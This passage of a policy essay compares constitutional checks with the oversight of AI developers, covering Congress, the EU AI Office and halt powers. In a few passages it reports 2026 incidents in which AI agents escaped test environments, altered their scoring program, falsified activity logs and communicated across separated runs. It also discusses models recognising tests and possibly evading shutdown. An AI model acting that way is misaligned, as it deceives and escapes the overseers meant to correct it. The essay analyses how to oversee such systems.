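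Mother Jones dismissed Hawley's investigation as a mild concession to public anger. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, so some caution is warranted, but the slow and partial response to the House supports the magazine's doubts. Congress obtained some logs through these inquiries and put its questions on the record, but most of what the public knows about the attack still came from the companies, the outside investigators and the press.

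### The dispute over a new committee

Many committees deal with AI, including those on commerce, intelligence, banking and energy. In September two Democratic senators, Luján and Ruben Gallego, asked for a select committee on AI, meaning one created for a particular subject. According to *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026), Luján wanted it to hold hearings, build expertise and coordinate the other committees without replacing them. Senator John Hickenlooper took up the idea in November, complaining that Democrats had achieved little since forming an AI working group three years earlier.

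Existing committees have resisted the idea of a select committee on AI. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense". Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming House chairs have lobbied against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. Representative Jay Obernolte met the same resistance when he proposed a House committee in early 2025, according to FedScoop's *California Republican looks to codify NAIRR, establish select committee on AI*.

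The chairs are protecting their own influence, as Madison expected office-holders to, but here their ambition checks other parts of Congress instead of the executive or the companies. They also have a reasonable argument, since a new committee would need time to learn what existing staff already know. The Senate's intelligence committee, created in 1976, suggests how a new committee could be worth the disruption. It has specialist staff and secure rooms, and the law requires intelligence agencies to keep it informed of their activities. An AI committee would gain much more from a similar duty on developers than from the power to hold more hearings.

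Senator Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee of both houses, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership on 1 December. Schumer, who had not taken a public position on the committee, won 38 to 12, according to The Korea Times' *Schumer defeats leftist challenge to lead US Senate Democrats* (2026). The Senate had still not settled the question of the committee on 4 December, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

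### What the November elections changed

Democrats will take control of both houses, and their subpoena power, on 3 January 2027. A president can veto a bill but not a subpoena, so the elections strengthened Congress's power to gather evidence much more than its power to regulate AI. Democratic committee chairs could then demand the logs that OpenAI withheld in August.

On 12 November, before the handover, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies to preserve their records. Her letters to companies and individuals warned that failing to do so might count as obstructing Congress, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026). The logs of an AI system's actions would need similar protection, since a company can't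 hand over logs it has deleted, even under subpoena.

AI safety will have to compete for the committees' time. Many of the promises collected in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern the chipmaker Nvidia, its dealings with China and President Trump's part in Jensen Huang's return as chief executive. Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, before the new majority took over, so Congress can move quickly when both parties care enough.

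### Slow and inexpert, but elected

A legislature that adjourns for weeks should not be the only body able to respond to an emergency. Congress received part of OpenAI's logs about seven weeks after the attack, while OpenAI's staff stopped the runaway training run of 20 September within hours. In mid-September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for immediate action on AI, just before a recess that would last until after the elections, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

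Congress also lacks experts, and its members know it. In AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Representative Maxwell Frost said he had no faith in the institution to set sensible limits on AI. A revived Office of Technology Assessment could help, but its old reports often took a year or more, and a developer might release several models in that time. The office would have to publish short assessments quickly and update them.

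Legislators can be captured too. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a $100 million fund. It spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, in a congressional primary, according to Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*. The group also endorsed Josh Gottheimer, who co-chairs the House Democrats' AI commission. Gottheimer has still proposed mandatory government review of AI models, so campaign money does not reliably buy opposition to regulation. But the spending against Bores may deter other legislators from writing AI safety laws.

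The case for Congress is that its members are elected, unlike embedded evaluators, company trustees and chief executives, and that a decision to accept some risk of disaster in return for economic growth affects everyone. AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll thought AI had developed too fast. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cites an NBC exit poll in which AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor for 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans. These polls show public concern, but they don't show support for a particular threshold or type of regulator, and the exit poll mixes fears about AI with local anger over data centres.

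Congress is better suited to deciding how much risk developers may take, and to checking afterwards whether they stayed within that limit, than to judging a model the week before its release. An overseer that answered to Congress would help it set that limit and check compliance, but someone else would still have to be able to stop a model within hours.

### The six answers

| Question | Government Accountability Office | Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–95 | UK Comptroller and Auditor General |
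|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | The president, with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders suggest names | A board of 12 legislators, half from each party | The monarch, after a Commons vote on a candidate agreed by the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee |
| Who can remove it? | Congress, for listed reasons and subject to a presidential veto, or by impeachment | The board; Congress closed the office by ending its funding | The monarch, at the request of both Houses |
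| Who pays it? | Congress, every year | Congress, every year | The general account pays the salary; a commission of MPs examines the budget |
| What can it see? | Federal agencies' records, but few private ones | What agencies and companies shared, or what its board demanded by subpoena | Documents that government departments hold |
| Can it halt work? | No | No | It can refuse to release money that Parliament has not granted, but cannot stop a lawful programme |
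| Who can overrule it? | Agencies can reject its recommendations; Congress decides whether to act | Congress could ignore its reports | Ministers can reject its recommendations, but cannot change its reports |

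## The European Union's AI Office

The European Union has given its executive, the European Commission, the power both to compel access to frontier models and to take them off the market. American law makes these two powers hard to combine with independence. The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which began enforcing the rules for these models on 2 August 2026. By early December the Office had sent developers many questions, but the Commission had announced no fine or restriction.

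### Who does what

The AI Act became law in 2024 after the elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, both passed it. Companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe must document them and publish a summary of the training content. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act.

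Only the European Parliament and the Council can rewrite these duties, as they did for other parts of the Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus. The Commission can adjust the computing threshold on its own, but either the Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months. The US Supreme Court forbade this kind of veto in *INS v. Chadha*.

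Article 88 gives the Commission the exclusive power to enforce the duties and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. Legally, the Office is only a function of the Commission, and any reference to the Office in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission.

The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to a scientific panel, which advises the AI Office and can warn it of dangers. Each member state has a representative on the AI Board. The Office must consult or inform the Board at certain points, but the Board cannot veto the Office's decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union reviews the Commission's decisions.

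### From an alert to a court

Suppose some members of the panel suspect that a model on sale in Europe can help attackers shut down hospital networks. Article 90 lets the panel send the Office a "qualified alert" with its reasons. Article 18 of a separate regulation on the panel requires a majority of the members, so at least 31 of the 60 would have to vote for the alert.

The Commission could then ask the developer for documents and test results. The Office could evaluate the model under Article 92 if these were not enough, or if it wanted to investigate the danger directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing. By contrast, METR, the best-placed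 of the evaluators inside Anthropic, cannot see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

The Commission can hire outside experts for the evaluation, but it must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. The agreements that METR and Apollo Research have signed with American companies could therefore make the Commission less likely to hire them.

If the evaluation confirmed the danger, the Commission could use Article 93 to request safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. The developer could instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

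The July regulation also lets the Commission issue an interim order taking a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if the matter is urgent and there appears to be a breach of the Act. The Act's articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim orders. The Commission added them in its procedural rules, with the approval of a committee of member states, so a developer might argue in court that the Commission had exceeded its authority.

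The developer could ask the General Court, the lower of the Union's two main courts, to annul a restriction, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The restriction would stay in force in the meantime unless a judge suspended it. The judges can also change the amount of a fine, and may even raise it. Such cases can take more than a decade. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for abusing its market power, and Intel did not defeat that fine until 2024.

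| Step | Legal basis | What the Commission may do | What it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Article 90 | Investigate, or take no action | Inform the AI Board before using its powers |
| Information request | Article 91 | Demand documents and answers | State its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines |
| Evaluation | Article 92 | Test the model or appoint experts to do so | Consult the AI Board first |
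| Corrective measures | Article 93 | Request safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Evaluate the model before requesting safeguards against a systemic risk |
| Fine | Article 101 | Impose one, up to the maximum | Give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings |
| Court challenge | The EU treaties | Defend or withdraw its decision | Comply with the judgment |

Every step towards a restriction is discretionary, while most of the compulsory steps protect the developer or keep member states informed. The panel does not have to send an alert, and the Commission does not have to act on one. Suing the Commission for inaction would also be hard, because the Act permits it to intervene but rarely requires it to.

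### Models that are not on the market

The prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was never on sale, and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this leaves Europeans "unprotected", according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

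The European Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that the duty to manage systemic risk starts with a model's large pre-training run. Article 55 of the AI Act supports this reading because it covers risks that stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no consensus on this point, because the Act is product legislation built around the moment a product enters the market.

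Even if the Commission is right about the duty, it cannot withdraw from sale a model that the developer uses only internally. It would have to request a safeguard instead, which Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggests could include cutting off internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. A company that sells other models in Europe would have reason to comply, since a fine is based on its worldwide turnover, but the Commission has no express power to stop a training run in California.

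### Who can dismiss the overseer

The AI Office has no independence from the Commission, which appoints its head and can move them to another post. EU officials are hard to dismiss, so a head who was moved would keep a salary and a career. In the removal model used earlier, *L* would be fairly small, but *p* would depend on superiors who might want a different decision.

The Commission is much more secure. It has 27 members, one from each member state, who serve five-year terms. Parliament can dismiss them only as a group, through a censure vote that needs two thirds of the votes cast and the support of a majority of all MEPs. No censure vote has succeeded. In March 1999 the Commission led by Jacques Santer resigned after a report on fraud and mismanagement, when it seemed likely to lose one. In July 2025 a motion against Ursula von der Leyen's Commission failed by 360 votes to 175.

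Censure is therefore a poor way to correct a decision about one AI model. Parliament would have to remove the commissioners for trade and agriculture along with the one responsible for AI. It can ask the Commission's president to dismiss a single commissioner, but she can refuse. Members who think the AI Office is too timid can hold hearings, cut its budget with the Council's agreement or amend the Act, although only the Commission can normally propose an amendment.

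### The Union's dual executive

Some political scientists, including Simon Hix, describe the Union's executive as dual. National leaders set the Union's general direction in the European Council, while the Commission proposes and enforces laws. The leaders nominate the Commission's president and Parliament elects her, but the leaders cannot dismiss her. Since only Parliament can dismiss the Commission, the arrangement resembles the premier-presidential form of semi-presidential government.

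During its term, the Commission can restrict a model without losing office, even if the French or German government wants that model on sale. The treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from governments. But each government proposes a commissioner for the next term, so a commissioner who wants to be reappointed has a reason to consider their government's wishes.

Shared power also makes it harder to know whom to blame. After a disaster, the Commission could blame national governments for giving it too few staff, and they could reply that enforcement was the Commission's job. An American president would find it harder to shift the blame, because he or she can dismiss the official responsible.

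### Enforcement since August 2026

The Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese firms. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office had been very cooperative until then.

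The Office's knowledge of the summer's break-ins has been patchy. A Commission spokesman confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident in May, when its models got out of a test environment and reached RubyGems, a site where programmers share code (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents without undue delay but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026) concludes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

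The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) dates this to early November, while Bloomberg's sources put it in October. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and what the companies had changed since. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

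OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against them in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

No public report shows a formal evaluation under Article 92. The EU did test Anthropic's Mythos, but only after months of delay following the American export-control orders, and an EU official admitted to AFP that this could happen again. A legal right to see a model may be of little use if the developer's home government forbids sharing it. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

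The AI Office employs about 125 people, and its evaluation unit had 36 in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is fewer than four people for each company that received the safety questions. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the Union to become able to check those claims, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

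The Office also has a whistleblower tool that lets a developer's employees or contractors report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Companies that build products on someone else's model can file formal complaints about its developer.

### Promoting an industry and policing it

Virkkunen is also responsible for helping Europe's AI industry grow. In the interview that TVN24 reported, she called faster development of European models the most important task, so that Europe would not depend on American and Chinese ones. The AI Office also handles both enforcement and support for innovation, and its staff reported on both at a November meeting with outside advisers.

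Benifei has called for the Office to have more staff and "operational independence". The worry is that officials who want European companies to catch up will hesitate to burden them with regulation. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European companies such as France's Mistral. The same motive could make the Commission too hard on foreign developers. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and a fine on OpenAI would look more suspect if it came from a body that promotes OpenAI's rivals.

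The Commission answers that the two goals support each other. Virkkunen said the Act "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, and the Commission's spokesman called the rules "fully fit for purpose". Both statements defend the rules, but neither explains why the same officials should both promote and investigate companies.

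The Commission's record in competition law is a better defence. In 2019 it blocked a merger of Siemens's and Alstom's train businesses, although the French and German governments wanted a European champion. But its competition officials had decades of experience and their own department, and the AI Office has neither.

Moving enforcement to a separate agency would raise a legal problem. In *Meroni v High Authority* (1958), the Court of Justice ruled that European institutions could not hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. The Court has since relaxed the rule, notably in a 2014 case on financial markets, but an agency free to decide how much danger is acceptable might still break it. The European Central Bank avoids the problem because the treaties guarantee its independence. Giving an AI agency the same protection would mean amending the treaties, which requires the agreement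 of every member state. An easier reform would keep the final decision with the Commission but let the Office publish its evaluations without a commissioner's approval.

### The six answers

| Question | The AI Office |
|---|---|
| Who appoints the overseer? | The Commission appoints the Office's head; national leaders nominate the Commission's president, and Parliament elects her |
| Who can remove it? | The Commission can reassign the head; Parliament can dismiss only the whole Commission, by a two-thirds vote |
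| Who pays it? | The EU budget, which Parliament and the Council adopt each year |
| What can it see? | By law, documents, source code, weights and anything else an evaluation needs; in practice, mostly what developers have reported so far |
| Can it halt work? | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the European market; its power over training and internal use is disputed |
| Who can overrule it? | The Commission, then the EU courts; Parliament and the Council can change the law |

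## Where the comparison with government fails

The European Commission can take a model off the market in 27 countries, but it cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded. Constitutions rarely have to deal with this problem, because people cannot copy a government institution as they can a model. Several such differences weaken the comparison between governing a country and overseeing an AI developer, though some matter less than they first appear.

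### A developer is not a branch of government

A branch of government holds powers that a constitution grants and can take away, whereas a developer owns its models, can move its work elsewhere and competes with other developers. Madison's checks also work in both directions, since the president can veto Congress's bills and Congress can refuse the president money. Few people would give a company a veto over its regulator. A developer does need protection from bad decisions, but requiring the regulator to give written reasons and letting the developer appeal to a court can provide that without giving it a share in government.

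Ownership alone proves little, since governments license banks and drug companies that also own their assets. The threat to leave is more serious, though a developer can move its legal address much more easily than its data centres, staff and customers. The EU's rules apply to any model on sale in Europe, wherever the developer trained it. Private agreements are easier to escape. *Who Can Say No?* proposes contracts that let an outside supervisor stop some of a developer's work, but concedes that a company facing a costly stop could withdraw, restructure or move the work outside the contract's scope.

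Rivals are the hardest problem, because halting one developer may send its customers and engineers to another. Suppose rivals take up a share *s* of the halted work, and the work is *k* times as dangerous in their hands. The halt reduces the total danger only if

*s* × *k* < 1.

If rivals take up 60% of the work and are just as careful, the total danger falls by 40%. If the work is twice as dangerous when rivals do it, the total danger rises by 20%.

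This is a reason to apply the same halt to every developer doing similar work. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that binding stops take effect only after a set number of developers have signed, as many treaties do. That would protect the first company to sign, but no stop would bind anyone while the others decided whether to join.

### Control along the supply chain

Even if every developer signed, none would control everything that happens to its models. The paper *Who Can Say No?*, by Rikard Rosenbacke and three co-authors, describes a chain that runs through computing power, models, applications and the organisations that use them. Chipmakers and cloud companies can refuse to supply computing power. Developers can change or withhold a model. A hospital or bank can overrule a model's output, investors can refuse money, and insurers can refuse cover.

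The paper defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it and intervene in time to make a difference. It argues that organisations are gradually giving this ability away by delegating. Developers build the systems, outside evaluators can inspect them and warn of problems, and governments can regulate within their borders, but no structure connects these roles.

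Federal countries also divide power between levels, but their constitutions set which level prevails in a dispute. Wang (2026) suggests a similar rule for AI in *Final Authority in AI Governance*. The developer would keep strong control over dangerous capabilities, while the organisation using the model would decide whether the model may take a particular action, such as changing a live computer system, because that organisation bears the consequences. Wang finds that official frameworks in five jurisdictions, including the EU and the United States, already spread responsibility between developers and users. He works for a company and favours a particular system for recording such decisions, so his conclusion needs independent support. His rule wouldn't have helped with the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI was both the developer and the user.

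Rosenbacke and his co-authors would begin with disclosure. Everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI would publish who can stop it, with a named person, a date, a measurable number and a statement of whether anyone has ever used or tested the stop. Contracts and then laws would follow. The plan relies on investors and customers to avoid companies that give no proper answer, but the authors also say that investors have bet on speed. Investors briefly valued Anthropic above $2 trillion in November, after it had dropped its pledge to pause. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way.

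### What would make an overseer object

Madison relied on office-holders to defend their own institutions. Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes, two American law professors, argue in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that politicians rarely do this. Voters reward them for policies and party success, and seldom for protecting the powers of the House or the Senate. A senator therefore has a strong reason to resist a president from the other party but little reason to resist one from her own. In practice, the branches mostly cooperate when one party controls both.

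The evidence is mixed. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found in *Delegating Powers* (1999) that Congress gives agencies less discretion when the president belongs to the other party. But David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that between 1946 and 1990, when the parties were less polarised than they are now, there were about as many major investigations of the executive under one-party control as under divided control.

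If Levinson and Pildes are right, creating an independent AI office will not by itself make anyone want to use its powers. An AI overseer also lacks the partisan motive they describe, because developers are not a political party and no organised opposition takes office when one of them fails. The law would therefore have to give the overseer some other motive.

One way is to give the power to investigate to people who already want to use it. In Germany, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the main house of parliament, can force an inquiry, so the opposition can often start one without the majority's consent. A similar rule in Congress could have let House Democrats demand OpenAI's logs in August 2026 instead of asking for them.

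Another is to create an office whose only job is to object, since arguing against a release takes less courage when it is your job. For about four centuries, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate, an official who argued against every candidate for sainthood. Pope John Paul II weakened the office in 1983. *Who Can Say No?* points out that he canonised more saints than all the popes of the previous five centuries together. Weakening the office may not explain the increase, because he also simplified the rest of the procedure and wanted more saints.

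Paying whistleblowers can also help. The SEC gives them 10% to 30% of the fines it collects in large cases. Similar rewards might lead an AI company's employees to reveal evidence that evaluators would miss, but the rewards would also encourage weak complaints. They would give employees no incentive to report a danger that violated no rule, since there would be no fine to share.

Madison's office-holders needed comparable means as well as a motive to check one another, but an AI overseer has far fewer means than the developer. A rule that bars the sale of a model until the overseer approves it closes part of this gap, because the developer then has to produce the evidence. This rule helps less during training, when the overseer has to notice a problem while the work continues.

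### Overseers who cannot understand what they oversee

Even a determined and well-funded overseer has to understand what it oversees well enough to judge it. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government take this understanding for granted because rulers and the ruled have always had roughly similar minds. He draws six requirements from political theory and AI safety research and tests each on an existing institution. He then applies all six to an imagined AI system that is far more capable than any human institution and has limited authority to govern people.

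| Requirement | Existing case | Result for the imagined AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: people can assess the reasons for decisions | COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face consequences | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Depends on technical progress |
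| Non-domination: those affected can effectively contest its power | The European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity: power stays at the lowest level that can use it well | National parliaments' warnings about draft EU laws | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience: the wider system survives its failure | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

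The four failures come from the gap in capability and would persist however engineers built the system. Legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target. They would have no comparable check on the imagined system. COMPAS is harder to check than a central bank, but only because its maker keeps the method secret, and a trained reviewer who saw it could follow the statistics. People might be unable to follow the imagined system's reasoning even with full access to it. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination would then fail together, because each depends on people being able to judge what the system does.

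Rost examines an AI that governs people, whereas an overseer of Anthropic would be a person checking other people and the models they build. His conclusions therefore don't show that such an overseer must fail. They also rest on conceptual argument rather than experiment. Rost acknowledges the objection that his result was inevitable because democratic theory already requires reasons that citizens can understand, and he replies that the same requirements produce mixed results for existing institutions.

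His second paper, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), is closer to the problem of overseeing a developer. It rates six current arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each requirement. Developers' voluntary commitments failed on legitimacy, accountability, non-domination and resilience, a different set of four from the one in the first paper. The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI did best and was strained only on resilience.

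Being open about a model may not be enough if the model can recognise tests. Rost cites research in which models did so with up to about 80% accuracy, and he argues that even full access to a model's weights may not reveal how it will behave in use. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but cannot prove that it lacks one. Nuclear inspectors have an easier task, because they can count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium.

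An overseer can order a system shut down without understanding how it works, so a halt power is more robust than a duty to certify that a model is safe. The Food and Drug Administration lets a manufacturer agree in advance on a range of changes to a device, so that only changes outside the range need a new review. AI developers could do the same, although a model that recognised the tests might appear to stay inside the range when it had not.

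These ratings come from one person and six cases, and Rost offers the patterns as hypotheses. Voluntary commitments may have done badly because they are voluntary, not because the models are hard to understand. Without them, the number of strained or failing ratings is three for sentencing tools, one for medical devices, three for the EU's AI Act and four for the UK's AI Security Institute, which is hardly a steady rise with the capability of the systems. (He counts nuclear inspection separately, because it does not oversee AI.)

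Governments hire experts and watch results to oversee many things that most officials don't understand. This works for inflation because new figures arrive every month. There may be no such figures for a rare AI catastrophe until it happens, so an overseer who cannot judge the system directly has little other evidence.

### Hours, months and permanent mistakes

A developer may need to stop a training run within hours, while a legislature can take months to pass a law. But legislatures seldom manage emergencies themselves. They decide in advance what others may do, and an AI law could likewise set triggers for stopping a run, so that nobody has to debate the decision during an emergency. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7%, except near the end of the trading day.

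AI has no single number, like a share index, that could trigger a halt. A law could require one whenever a model reaches the open internet without permission, but someone would still have to detect the breach and decide whether it counts. As *Who Can Say No?* puts it, rules "do not eliminate discretion; they relocate it". OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A trigger would have helped only if it had covered that early traffic.

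The paper also proposes that developers publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. A growing gap between the two times would be a warning sign that checking was falling behind. It would not prove that a model was unsafe, since the length of a review doesn't show how good it was. Each developer would also state in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

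Temporary halts resemble emergency powers, which have a mixed history. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days in 458 BC. But the United States had more than 40 continuing national emergencies in October 2025, according to *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025). A 1976 law lets presidents renew an emergency every year. It originally let Congress end one without the president's agreement, but *INS v. Chadha* invalidated that power.

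In AI too, whoever orders a halt should not also decide whether to extend it. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a short emergency stop that only an independent body could prolong. The FRONTIER Act would instead let the secretary of commerce renew his own orders based on new findings. A halt is less dangerous than most emergency powers because it only stops activity. But repeated halts could ruin a company the government dislikes, and officials could use an emergency, such as a rival country's breakthrough, to justify skipping safety tests.

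Governments can repeal a bad law, although they cannot undo all the harm it has caused, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot get the copies back. In the earlier decision model, an overseer with a secure post had a threshold of 9% when *B*, the value of blocking a dangerous model, was 100 and *C*, the loss from blocking a safe one, was 10. Those values suit a model that nobody can recall. If the developer can withdraw the model before it does much harm, *B* might be only 10, and the threshold rises to 50%. A regulator could therefore reasonably let a company sell access to a model while forbidding it to publish the weights, because a later court victory or change in the law could not reverse their release.

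### A system that can act by itself

Madison designed checks for people who use power, and did not expect their tools to act on their own. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that some AI systems have become a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses. A system counts as an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, must adapt to what it does and cannot easily bypass it. It does not need consciousness or rights. The paper compares this to how courts came to treat companies as actors without believing they had minds.

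The definition is broad enough to be risky. One of the paper's examples is the algorithm that assigned British students' grades in 2020, after the government cancelled their exams. It lowered the grades of many students from disadvantaged schools, and public anger forced the government to drop it. The students reasonably blamed ministers, who had chosen the algorithm and could withdraw it. Calling such a system an actor could give officials and companies an excuse. The paper concedes that its framework does not settle who is responsible when AI causes harm.

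The idea fits autonomous agents better. During the 2026 incidents, agents altered the program that scored them and falsified records of their own activity, according to a United Nations panel cited in *Who Can Say No?*. Governments have some experience of such behavior, because civil servants and soldiers sometimes deceive their superiors too, but people can lose their pay, career or freedom. The removal model assumes that a dismissed overseer loses something, *L*, and an AI agent has no salary or career to lose. If a model did act to avoid shutdown, threatening to shut it down might encourage it to hide what it was doing.

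Designers also cannot assume that AI systems will check one another. Rost suggests that several systems with different objectives might avoid some of the failures of a single system. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents communicated across test runs that the company meant to keep separate. Copies of one model may cooperate across such boundaries, much as members of one party cooperate across two branches of government.

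Controls on agents therefore have to be partly technical. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that each agent have a named owner, a written purpose, only the permissions it needs and an expiry date, and that a separate system record what it does. The owner can be held responsible for the agent, and the expiry date works like a sunset clause in a law. Neither replaces reliable monitoring and shutdown, which the paper assumes engineers can provide.

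### When the state is the danger

Most of these designs treat the government as a check on the developer, but the government also uses AI. In an October 2025 lecture, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, argued that AI could give the president far more power. He said it could supply reasons for permanent emergencies, let officials enforce every law against everyone, flood public debate with government messages, and speed up secret military decisions so much that overseers could not check them.

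Rozenshtein's most original argument concerns the president's control of his own officials. No president can follow what nearly three million federal employees do. Harry Truman joked that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders as president and nothing would happen. Rozenshtein thinks AI could remove this practical limit. Officials could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, then use it to check every memo and recommendation against his likely wishes, even on a matter he had never heard of, such as a wetlands permit.

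Rozenshtein spoke eight months before *Trump v. Slaughter* gave the president more legal control over agencies. His evidence that AI will complete that control is weak. He reports that the Trump administration used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs, which is much more limited than directing their decisions. A model trained on a president's words could also be wrong about what the president wants, and the officials who maintained it would gain power of their own.

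One argument for such control is that it would make officials follow the choices of an elected president. Rozenshtein sees this control as the logical result of the Supreme Court's reasoning, and as a reason to doubt that reasoning. He thinks disagreement and delay among officials may help protect the public from tyranny. But officials can also obstruct a president who is carrying out lawful promises, so his argument does not justify all such friction.

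Rozenshtein's argument implies that a president who could halt a developer's models could press the company to supply systems that served the president, then use them to control the officials meant to oversee the presidency. A developer's freedom to refuse is therefore a check on the state. That freedom is weaker for models with public weights, and Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not stop the government from using Llama. Congress could require its own approval before agencies use powerful AI systems, but he expects presidents to veto limits on their power. *The Digital Gorilla* recommends automatic end dates for AI systems that governments introduce in an emergency, with independent boards able to withdraw permission sooner.

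### What still transfers

Removal rules and separate funding transfer best from government to AI because they affect the overseer, who has a career to consider whether she oversees an agency or an AI developer. When a software failure could kill astronauts, NASA already has the software reviewed by a separate team with its own managers and budget.

Publication also carries over from government to AI, and a developer can start it without waiting for its rivals or for a law. It should cover decisions not to act as well as findings of danger. Switzerland's financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. A duty to publish its reasons each time it held back would have let others challenge those decisions earlier.

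| Feature of government | Does it transfer to AI? | What limits it or has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on who can dismiss the overseer | Yes | They protect the overseer's judgment but cannot improve it |
| Separate funding | Yes | The overseer may still depend on the developer for access and expertise |
| Publication of findings and reasons | Mostly | Some details must stay secret, and a model may behave differently under testing |
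| Power to halt | Partly | It needs monitoring, a shutdown that works and rules that cover rivals |
| Rivalry between office-holders | No | The law has to give someone a reason to object |
| Correcting mistakes later | Not for published weights | Approval has to come before release |
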